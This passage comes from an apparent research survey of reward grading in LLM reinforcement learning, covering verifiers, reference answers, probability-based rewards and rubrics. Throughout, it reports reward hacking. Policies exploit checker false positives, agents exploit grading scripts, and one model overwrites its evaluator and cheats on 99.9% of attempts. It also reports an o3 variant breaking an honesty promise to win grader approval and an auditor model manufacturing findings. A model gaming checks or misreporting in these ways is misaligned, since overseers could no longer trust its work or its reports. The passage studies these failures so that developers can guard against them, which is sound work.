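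A* is the usual GRPO advantage, computed from the true rewards instead of the corrupted ones. C(t) is positive if answers containing the trigger are right more often than the other answers in their groups.

To test these predictors, the researchers chose 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's initial answers. They trained one model per phrase, using a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase. They describe four of these runs in detail.

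| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase in correct working |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in correct working |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |

A phrase that accompanies good answers spreads along with them until the checker accepts nearly everything and learning stops. A phrase that accompanies bad answers takes over if it is common enough at the start, and otherwise dies out as the policy learns the task. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the damage follows the product of the two quantities, but these four runs don't fit a simple product. The products for the last two rows differ only by a factor of two, yet one policy collapsed and the other did almost as well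 as with a faultless checker. The outcome seems to depend instead on whether the phrase starts above some threshold frequency that lets it take over before the policy learns the task.

When the checker accepted only 80% of the wrong answers containing "python", training was much slower but the policies no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the error at all, probably because genuine attempts soon succeeded more than half the time. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the same error did not harm it.

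Egashira and colleagues found evidence against judging graders by their error rates. They took the checker that accepted approximate answers and halved its accepted range, keeping only values on one side of the right answer. The checker now accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the policies trained with it were worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided errors seem to have pushed the policy toward consistently over- or underestimating.

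The same outcomes appeared with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model. But all the experiments used one kind of arithmetic problem and simple planted errors. The study also doesn't show what happens with triggers as rare as one in a thousand, since every phrase in the 51-run test appeared in at least 5% of answers. Computing conditional advantage requires true rewards, so a developer could estimate it on checkable tasks but not on essays.

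### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Errors that nobody planted can have the same effect. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with several graders, each of which ran math-verify first. In the hybrid graders, a small language model then rechecked every answer that math-verify had rejected, to recover correct answers in unusual formats.

The policy's average benchmark score reached 57.3 when the second grader was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to verify answers, compared with 55.0 with math-verify alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to verify answers. On a fixed test set of answers that math-verify had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. Based on these gains, it should have been a better grader.

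The fine-tuned verifier did worse in training. After about 450 iterations, the reward surged. To check whether the policy had improved, the researchers had GPT-4o regrade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's scores did not rise with the reward, and toward the end they dropped steeply, along with the benchmark results. The best checkpoint from this run averaged only 55.6. On a second set of mathematics problems, the fine-tuned verifier again led to a decline, from 58.7 to 55.5.

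Policies in this and other studies have collapsed onto empty or formulaic answers that judges accepted. Whether a policy collapses can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed against the same judge, so one successful run is weak evidence that a grader is safe.

A grader can also have flaws that training doesn't expose. Huang and colleagues wrote wrong answers designed to fool verifiers and tested them on 471 problems. The untrained small model accepted more than a fifth of the answers of several types, although the policy had never exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a stronger policy might exploit the same grader. Larger judges were usually harder to fool, but not always. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of these answers on average, while its math-specialized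 version accepted 12.0%.

A more accurate verifier is not necessarily easier to exploit. xVerify-3B was more accurate than the fine-tuned model on the fixed test, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78, and it accepted almost none of the deceptive answers. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout training. This difference could be because xVerify-3B gives its verdict directly, whereas the fine-tuned model first writes out its reasoning, which leaves more text for a misleading answer to influence. But the two verifiers also had different sizes and training data. Another verifier that writes out its reasoning, general-verifier, did best on the fixed test but accepted up to 28.5% of some types of deceptive answer. That weakness may help explain why the policy that Aggarwal and colleagues trained with general-verifier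 on the Principia problems ended up worse than it started.

Policies exploit graders on open-ended tasks too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other language models for hidden misbehavior. The policy exploited the first two rewards they tried, which scored each investigation separately, by manufacturing alarming findings or by describing conclusions it had not established. For one of the two, the researchers had planted the misbehavior, so knowing the right answer did not prevent exploitation. Rewards that compared two investigations were harder to exploit.

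### The structure of errors matters more than their rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of a grader's errors determines the kind of outcome training has, while the error rate affects how bad that outcome is. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. In one study with incomplete unit tests, the reward rose by 8.37 points more than it should have, but accuracy on new problems changed by 0.20 points.

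This distinction explains why two studies reached different conclusions. Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random and found that an imperfect verifier was good enough. Zhu and Kang used the policy's own mistakes as labels and found that noisy data was destructive.

Gupta and Joshi class those wrong labels as errors that a policy can't exploit. This is debatable, because Zhu and Kang's policy earned extra reward by repeating its mistakes. The damage may have been limited because each wrong label rewards one answer to one question, so there was no general trick to learn. By this reasoning, the most dangerous flaw is one that a policy can exploit on every question, and a general reward model grades the widest range of questions.

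The claim that exploitable errors do the most harm also risks being circular, because researchers often learn that an error is exploitable by watching a policy exploit it. Egashira and colleagues largely avoided this problem by measuring their two predictors before training.

The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Several important results come from one random seed or one pairing of policy and judge. Some Qwen models were probably also trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

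The reliance on Qwen matters because model families differ in how readily they exploit a grader. In one experiment, researchers trained six models on transcripts, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking, then used reinforcement learning with tests that the models could overwrite. Two of the models, both Qwen, began hacking within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all. The overall pattern plausibly holds for other models, because it follows from how reinforcement learning works, but the numbers may differ.

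### Policies exploit rule-based verifiers too

Defenders of reward models can reply that programs also have exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi collect evidence that rule-based grading in general can be exploited, although some developers have described exact matching against an answer key as impossible to hack. In one set of logic puzzles, models were supposed to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether their output classified the examples correctly. Trained models learned to list the classifications one by one, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The reward and the true score began to diverge after about 250 steps. In tests of AI agents graded by scripts, 13 leading models exploited the script in 0% to 22.3% of cases.

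Formal proof checkers have a related weakness. If someone mistranslates a problem into Lean's formal language, a valid proof may solve a different, easier problem. The type of grader matters even less if the policy can alter it. When researchers let Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini overwrite its evaluator, it ended up cheating on 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

Reward models do not have to be perfect, because rules can be exploited too. But most of the exploited rules checked something other than what the developers wanted, such as the model's classifications when they wanted it to find a general pattern. A rule that compares a short final answer with a correct key leaves little to exploit. In one study of MATH-500, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, while a language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of them. A programmer can also read a rule,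 find the flaw and test the repair, whereas nobody can list all the inputs that would mislead a neural network.

Gupta and Joshi therefore think DeepSeek's choice of rule-based rewards was sound. They add that replacing rules with a judge is dangerous only if the policy can trigger the judge's false positives. To be as safe as a verifier, a reward model must make few such errors even on answers that training has selected for high scores. A test on a fixed set of answers can't show that it does.

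### Learning to pursue the grader's approval

In the examples so far, the policy may only have learned a habit that happened to earn reward. A more capable model could learn something more general: to work out what the grader rewards and provide it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A model can learn it even if the grader always rewards what the developers intended. In that case, a model that pursues approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal, so training can't favor one over the other. The two models behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent.

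The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents implying that the grader rewards one behavior, and a second copy on documents implying the opposite. The more the copies differ in behavior, the more the model is guided by what it thinks the grader rewards. They used fine-tuning because the model might disbelieve such claims in a prompt or recognize them as a test.

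They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader believed to reward completing the task | Promise broken, grader believed to reward honesty |
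|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, the model also followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers more often as training went on, though the trend varied between tests. Explicit training in reward hacking had a similar effect on another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, whose average shift toward the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

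This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes its grader rewards. It is weaker evidence about deployed models, because the o3 versions had no safety training and the conflicts were artificial. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so the two results are compatible, but the causes remain unclear.

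Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more common, because working out what the grader will reward can earn reward on any kind of task, whereas a skill like adding decimals earns it only on sums. If this reasoning is right, a general reward model could increase the pressure toward reward-seeking even if its scores were as accurate as a verifier's, because it would let developers train on a much wider variety of tasks.

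## Grading with a reference answer

A developer can make grading much easier by giving the grader a known answer, so that it compares answers instead of solving the problem. A reference also leaves the policy less to exploit, because a confident tone doesn't make a wrong answer match the reference. Policies have still learned to fool verifiers that had the reference.

### Finding questions with known answers

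Examinations are a large source of such questions. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used 638,000 college-level questions that experts wrote for Chinese examinations. The questions cover at least 48 subjects, most often basic medicine, law and economics. The researchers deleted the wrong options from each multiple-choice question and kept the right one as the reference, so the policy has to write its own answer. One question quotes the *Tao Te Ching* and asks about Laozi's view. The reference answer is that this view "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". Many differently worded answers would be right, and no set of rules could cover them all.

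If the developers had kept the options, a program could have checked the chosen letter, but multiple-choice questions seem to be worse training material. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote problems on the same topics in three formats and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each. It averaged 31.8 on benchmarks after training on problems with answers such as equations and matrices, 31.2 with numerical answers and 25.2 with multiple choice. Training on multiple-choice problems gave the lowest scores even on multiple-choice tests. One likely reason is that a model can work backward from the options instead of deriving the answer.

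*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also draws its questions from the web. It started from about 5 million web-crawled instructions, went back to the original pages, and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick out questions with short, checkable answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash then tried each question eight times. The researchers dropped questions it always got right, as too easy, and questions it never got right, because the reference answer might be wrong. About 230,000 questions remained. Gemini can also fail all eight times because a question is too hard for it, so this filter removes some of the most useful questions for training a stronger model.

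References written by language models need particular care because they can be wrong. Su and colleagues also trained on NaturalReasoning, a dataset with such references. One of the four examples they printed from it asks for the second derivative of 2x³e^(4x), which is (12x + 48x² + 32x³)e^(4x). The reference has no 12x term, so a verifier that compares answers accurately would reject the correct one. For the Principia Collection, Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B answer each problem eight times and kept an answer as the reference if at least five attempts agreed. If the model tends to make the same mistake on a problem, that mistake can become the reference.

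Even if every reference answer were perfect, this method would work for only some tasks. The references for the examination questions averaged about four words, and Su and colleagues leave longer answers, such as competition proofs, to future work. Tasks such as writing an essay or a research plan have no single answer to compare with.

### Training a model to compare answers

A model-based verifier usually takes the question, the reference and the policy's final answer as input. It needs the question because that determines which answers are equivalent. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the problem is to find the work needed to push a box. The reference is 4.9 J, and the rule-based verifier rejected the policy's answer of 4.9 N·m. The two are equal here because the quantity is work, but newton-metres are also the unit of torque.

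Su and colleagues show their verifier only the last line of the solution and tell it to answer "no" if that line is unclear. Hiding the reasoning prevents a persuasive argument from swaying the verdict, but it also prevents the verifier from detecting invalid steps.

Both teams trained a small verifier to imitate a larger model's verdicts. Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions. It gave four answers to each question, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged them. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter verifier, RM-7B, on all 160,000 answers and verdicts, which include early attempts as well as better ones from later in training. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash's solutions and verdicts to train general-verifier, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that did badly in the Principia experiment. General-verifier writes out its reasoning before giving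 a verdict, whereas RM-7B gives its verdict directly.

Of 50,000 answers that Gemini considered correct, general-verifier accepted 78.7% and the rule-based verifier 22.2%, so general-verifier had far fewer false negatives. This test couldn't measure false positives, general-verifier's main weakness in later tests, because the sample contained no answers that Gemini considered wrong.

A model may not need special training to grade answers against a reference. Aggarwal and colleagues built their test from 100 answers that math-verify accepted and o3 rejected, and 100 that o3 accepted and math-verify rejected. Two people judged each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both gave the same clear verdict. Qwen3-4B, a general model not trained as a verifier, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of them. CompassVerifier-32B, which is eight times as large and fine-tuned for the task,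 agreed on 91.7%, a difference of one answer.

### Using the verifier's confidence as the reward

A verifier that answers "yes" or "no" also assigns a probability to each word. Su and colleagues use these probabilities as a soft reward:

r = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The soft reward may help because it contains less noise. If the verifier draws its verdict at random from its probabilities, an answer with r = 0.7 gets 1 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise. The soft reward is 0.7 every time, so it has the same average without the random variation. This explanation is simpler than theirs, which is that the soft reward gives finer feedback for answers that are partly right or ambiguous. A score of 0.7 means that the verifier is unsure, and an entirely wrong answer can still be hard to judge.

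The table shows how well Qwen2.5-7B answered 6,000 held-out exam questions after training. REINFORCE and RLOO are similar to GRPO but simpler, and they don't divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards.

| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | 24.2% | 26.3% | 22.6% |
| RM-7B, yes or no | 27.3% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| RM-7B, soft | 31.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |
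| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, soft | 30.3% | 30.6% | 27.0% |

The untrained policy scored 15.0%. Soft rewards helped with every algorithm on these questions, but not in school mathematics, where GRPO reached 64.0% with RM-7B's soft rewards and 64.8% with its yes-or-no verdicts. If soft rewards help by reducing noise, that would explain this difference too, because 91% of RM-7B's scores on a sample of mathematics data were below 0.1 or at least 0.9, which left little randomness to remove.

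These results probably overstate the benefit of RM-7B, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both labeled RM-7B's training data and graded the final test. If the larger model tends to accept certain wrong answers, RM-7B could learn to accept them too, the policy could learn to give them, and the test would count them as correct. The larger model agreed with people on 92.9% of 500 answers, so such errors are possible. With RLOO, RM-7B's lead over exact matching was 3.7 points on the examination questions, but 1.0 point on outside mathematics benchmarks and 2.3 points on outside general ones.

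Soft rewards also depend on how the verifier expresses confidence. Su and colleagues tried using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model for RM-7B, as the verifier without fine-tuning it. The policy scored 10.9% with REINFORCE and 0.3% with RLOO, but 27.1% with GRPO. They suggest that the small model gave correct answers very low probabilities even when its yes-or-no verdicts would have been accurate. GRPO may have done better because it divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences in reward, although it also used eight answers per question instead of four.

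A verifier that works for one policy can fail for another. When Su and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on mathematics using RM-7B's yes-or-no verdicts, it scored 23.1%, compared with 49.3% using rules and 49.7% using the 72-billion-parameter model's verdicts. This may be because RM-7B had learned only from a Qwen policy's answers.

As Su and colleagues increased the training data from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the policy's score rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with RM-7B but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact matching. The decline is surprising because exact matching produces almost no false positives, and in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic false negatives mostly just delayed learning. Su and colleagues blame the rigidity of the rules but don't show how it caused the decline. Until the cause is known, it isn't safe to assume that a checker is harmless because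 it errs only by rejecting right answers.

### Rewards from the policy's own probabilities

A separate verifier takes up memory and computing time. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, replaced it with a calculation they call VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning z about a question x. The training program then puts the reference answer y* after that reasoning and measures how likely the policy was to write it:

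R = π(y* | x, z)

This reward follows from exact matching. Suppose that only the exact text y* earns 1 and every other answer earns 0. The average reward over all the answers y that the policy might write after z is

Σ_y π(y | x, z) × 1[y = y*] = π(y* | x, z)

where 1[y = y*] is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. VeriFree thus gives the average directly, without the noise of sampling an answer. Training makes reasoning with an above-average R more likely. It also teaches the policy to write the reference after that reasoning, with a weight of R. If the reasoning leads to 7 apples and the reference is 6, the weight is small, so the policy doesn't learn to attach the right answer to reasoning that contradicts it.

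The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it becomes tiny for long references. Zhou, Liu and colleagues kept only references shorter than seven tokens. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, used the mean token probability instead:

r = (p_1 + … + p_n) / n

In their example, the three tokens of a reference answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The product, which is the probability of the whole sequence, is five times as large in the second case, but the mean rises only from 0.537 to 0.550. When they went back to using the product, the policy's score on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, dropped from 55.4 to 33.5.

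RLPR also subtracts the mean token probability that the policy gives the reference without reasoning, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. The subtraction is meant to remove credit for references that are easy to guess from the question. But the subtracted amount is the same for every answer to a question, so it would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The lower limit changes the reward by giving 0 to any reasoning that makes the reference less likely than it is without reasoning.

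To compare rewards directly, Yu and colleagues had people judge eight answers to each of 50 mathematics and 50 general questions. They measured how often each reward scored a right answer above a wrong one (AUC). For a grader that only accepts or rejects, with ties counted as half, AUC equals (1 + J) / 2. The rule-based verifier's AUC of 0.95 in mathematics corresponds to J = 0.90, close to the 0.89 calculated earlier from other data. On general questions, the rule-based verifier had an AUC of 0.61 (J = 0.22) and general-verifier 0.69 (J = 0.38). RLPR's reward beat general-verifier by at least 20% on those questions, even when its probabilities came from a model with half a billion parameters.

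VeriFree and RLPR score the reasoning and ignore the answer that the policy actually wrote. Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) scores the answer y. It takes the M pieces of reasoning z_1, …, z_M that the policy wrote for the same question and averages the reference's probability over them, giving more weight to those likely to produce y:

ρ(y, y*) = Σ_j π(y | x, z_j) π(y* | x, z_j) / Σ_j π(y | x, z_j)

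In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, the reference answer is 14, and CER gives the answers 14, 13 and 94 scores of 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004. The question asks for a count, so 13 is wrong, but it still gets almost a third of the maximum score. It gets credit because reasoning that could end in 13 could also end in 14. The paper attributes the score to 13 being close to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance.

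### A correct paraphrase that earns too little

All three methods reward the wording of the reference as well as its meaning. Take another question from the CER paper, "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference "No". Suppose the policy writes one sound piece of reasoning and one muddled one. After the sound reasoning, it answers either "No" or "Quantum physics is not deterministic", both correct. After the muddled reasoning, it answers "Yes" 95% of the time and "No" 5% of the time. The table shows the rewards when the sound reasoning is followed by the full sentence and when the muddled reasoning is followed by "Yes". The probabilities are invented, and the example assumes that "No" is a single token.

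| Reward | Correct sentence, if "No" was 50% likely | Correct sentence, if "No" was 2% likely | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier that recognizes paraphrases | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| VeriFree, or RLPR before subtraction | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| CER | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

If the policy is equally likely to write either correct answer, the probability-based rewards improve on exact matching. They give the full sentence only half the reward it should get, but ten times as much as the wrong answer. If the policy is much more likely to write the full sentence, they give the wrong answer a higher reward than the sentence. The difference is only 0.03, but GRPO would turn it into a full-sized update in the wrong direction if the other rewards in the group were similar.

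Training may partly correct this by teaching the policy to write in the style of the references, which helps with short factual answers but is a drawback for writing tasks. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested a direct remedy by adding equivalent correct answers to a mathematics dataset, and VeriFree's results improved slightly. But someone has to collect those answers, and an open-ended question has too many to list.

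Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, added a bonus for varied answers to RLPR's reward. Let r(y*) be the mean token probability of the reference and r(y) that of the policy's own answer, both after the same reasoning. The bonus depends on how much less likely the policy's answer is:

Δ = max(r(y*) − r(y), 0)

reward = (1 − β) r(y*) + βΔ, with the βΔ term included only if Δ ≤ r(y*) / γ

The idea is that two answers probably mean the same thing if the policy assigns both a high probability after the same reasoning. With the default settings, β = 0.01 and γ = 10, the bonus is at most 0.001, so it can influence GRPO only when the other rewards in a group are nearly equal. It also wouldn't help in the quantum physics example, where the policy assigns its own sentence at least as high a probability per token as "No", so Δ is zero. DARL rewards answers slightly less likely than the reference,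 which encourages variety but gives no bonus to a paraphrase that is already at least as likely as the reference.

Policies trained with DARL gave higher probabilities to reworded references than policies trained with RLPR did. On seven tests of logic, programming and writing, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.5 with DARL, 37.0 with RLPR and 35.9 with rule-based rewards. But a separate experiment suggests that the bonus caused only part of this gain. Setting β to 0 removes the bonus and leaves RLPR's reward. On three of the tests, the model averaged 59.2 with this setting and 62.6 with the bonus. In the main comparison, RLPR averaged 52.8 on the same three tests. Nearly two thirds of DARL's lead on them therefore appeared without the bonus, perhaps because of some other difference in training or testing.

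### Gains over rule-based verifiers

The next table compares policies trained on the same data with a rule-based reward and with an alternative. Each change is in points, averaged over that study's own benchmarks, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Reward and source of the comparison | Policy | Change from rule-based reward | How the tests were graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-7B, soft (Su and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | +3.7 to +7.7 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
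| general-verifier (Ma and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | +1.1 | Multiple choice; GPT-4o for mathematics |
| GPT-OSS-120B (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | +1.8 on DeepScaleR, +15.5 on Principia | o3 for mathematical objects; otherwise numbers and multiple choice |
| VeriFree (CER paper) | Qwen3-4B and 8B | −2.7 and −3.3 | Rules and multiple choice |
| CER (CER paper) | Qwen3-4B and 8B | +1.1 and +0.6 | Rules and multiple choice |
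| RLPR (Yu and colleagues) | Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.7, +3.8 and +1.0 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 |
| DARL, six reasoning tests (Huang, Lin and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | +3.4 and +2.5 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |

Most of the gains are small. The large ones come from data that the rules grade badly, either because the rules demand an exact match or because the answers are complicated expressions. A gain also appears on tests with fixed answers, so a lenient test grader doesn't explain the 15.5-point gain on Principia. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 22.7%, the untrained model 12.5%, and the policy trained with math-verify 5.5%. The alternatives add little where rules already work well. In the CER paper's experiments on mathematics data, CER finished 0.1 and 0.3 points behind the rules.

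The evidence conflicts on whether VeriFree performs as well as general-verifier. Zhou, Liu and colleagues reported that it matched or beat general-verifier, for example scoring 67.2% against 65.9% on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B. They didn't compare it with rules. In the CER paper, VeriFree scored 2.8 to 3.4 points lower than general-verifier on general data. The two studies used different selections of questions, and VeriFree is sensitive to the length of the references.

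The graders also make DARL's advantage uncertain. The scores it lists for Qwen2.5-7B with rules and with RLPR match those in the RLPR paper to the decimal. If Huang, Lin and colleagues copied them, the two sides of the comparison had different graders. Almost all of DARL's 1.3-point lead over RLPR on the reasoning tests comes from 30 competition problems with whole-number answers, where varied wording can't help.

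The CER paper got its best average scores by averaging CER with the rule-based reward. On general data, this gave 49.0 with Qwen3-4B and 52.5 with Qwen3-8B, slightly better than either reward alone. Rules recognize mathematical equivalence more reliably, while CER gives some credit to correct answers that the rules reject. Training with CER took 67.4 hours with sixteen pieces of reasoning per estimate, compared with 54.7 hours for rules. Using four pieces cut this to 55.6 hours and lowered the average by 0.7 points.

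### The same grader with and without a reference

Comparing the training methods above doesn't show how much the reference helps, because they all use one. The cleanest test is to have one grader judge the same answers with and without the reference. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-GRM, their generative reward model. It did worse than some scalar reward models on problems with checkable answers, and adding the reference to its prompt narrowed the gap.

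Yan and colleagues found that removing the reference answer raised Qwen3-32B's error rate on VerifyBench from about 4% to 21%, a difference that would matter a great deal in training. Suppose that the model errs at the same rate on right and wrong answers, and that the policy being trained solves a question 20% of the time. With the reference, 85% of the answers the model rewards would be correct. Without it, only 48% would be, so training would reward slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

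With a reference answer, a general language model can therefore grade mathematics almost as accurately as a rule-based verifier, and it can be much more accurate where answers vary in form. But someone must supply a correct answer to every training question. Huang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that DARL can't be used when only the questions are available, and neither can any other method in the table. For an essay, a developer could supply a good example, but a better essay might resemble it very little.

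## Grading with a rubric

A rubric is a list of what a good response to a particular task needs. A developer can write one even without a reference answer, for example for an essay or research plan. A judge scores each criterion separately, and a program combines the scores into a reward. A judge that can't reliably rate a medical answer as a whole may still be able to tell whether the answer states the right dose.

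### From criteria to a reward

Experts can write the criteria, but training takes thousands of rubrics, so developers often have a language model write them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. They gave the model each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had to spell out what to look for, so that a judge without specialist knowledge could apply it. The reference answer supplied the facts for the criteria, but an answer could meet them without resembling the reference.

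The model also labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. If s_j is 1 when the judge decides that an answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = (w_1 s_1 + … + w_k s_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. If a rubric has only one criterion and a program can check it, the reward is the same as in RLVR.

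One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A standard formula gives a total of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents). In the reference answer, the initial dose is only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidosis too fast can cause complications.

The table applies five of the question's criteria to two invented answers. Answer A works through the formula and recommends giving 150 mEq at once and the other 630 mEq within the four hours. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the calculation. In the last column, the judge wrongly accepts answer A's dose because the answer includes "150 mEq".

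| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer A, dose misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation of 780 mEq | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Says that the patient's values indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
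| **Reward** | | **0.54** | **0.54** | **0.81** |

If the grader judges every criterion correctly, an answer that recommends five times the reference dose ties with a safe one, because credit for good arithmetic offsets the penalty for the wrong dose. If the grader makes one mistake, the overdose answer scores clearly higher, and GRPO would reinforce it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness of weighted sums and an alternative: grouping criteria so that an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. A developer could go further and give no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion. But then an answer loses its whole reward if the judge wrongly rejects it on just one of them. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer graded on five essential criteria would pass only 59% of the time.

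Random errors affect weighted sums less. Suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria and the judge's false positive and false negative rates are both 10%. The random error in a single yes-or-no verdict has a standard deviation of 0.3, and averaging eight verdicts reduces it to about 0.11. An answer that meets one more criterion than another then gets a higher reward about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. This assumes the errors are independent. Averaging doesn't help if a confident tone makes the judge more lenient on every criterion.

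### Rubrics compared with an overall score

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared rubric rewards with having the same judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Their main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In relative terms, the best rubric method improved on the simple ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

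In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, weighting the criteria itself instead of using the formula above. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but harder to tune. A fixed set of general criteria, such as concision and correctness, did worse than criteria written for each question.

In a separate experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The table shows what the judge received in addition to the question and the policy's answer.

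| Extra information for the judge | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

Writing the rubric without a reference lowered the score by 3.9 points, about a third of the total improvement over simple ratings. Changing the model that wrote the rubrics recovered some of this. In another comparison without references, rubrics from six models led to scores of 31.1% to 34.2%, and GPT-4o's rubrics gave the highest. These lower figures are the relevant ones for tasks that have no reference answer. They still show a substantial gain, and a rubric alone was about as useful as a reference alone.

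Removing the pitfalls or the importance labels from the rubrics did not lower the trained policy's score. The policy scored 37.2% with full rubrics, 37.2% without the pitfalls, and 38.8% without the importance labels. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the generated pitfalls were too vague to help, because it is hard to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench test, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from the policy learning to exploit the grader's errors. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because its questions have fixed answers, but the gain there was smaller.

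A developer can also train a model specifically to write rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), rubrics from such a model produced better report-writing agents than either general criteria defined by people or rubrics written by GPT-5.

### A less accurate grader that trained better policies

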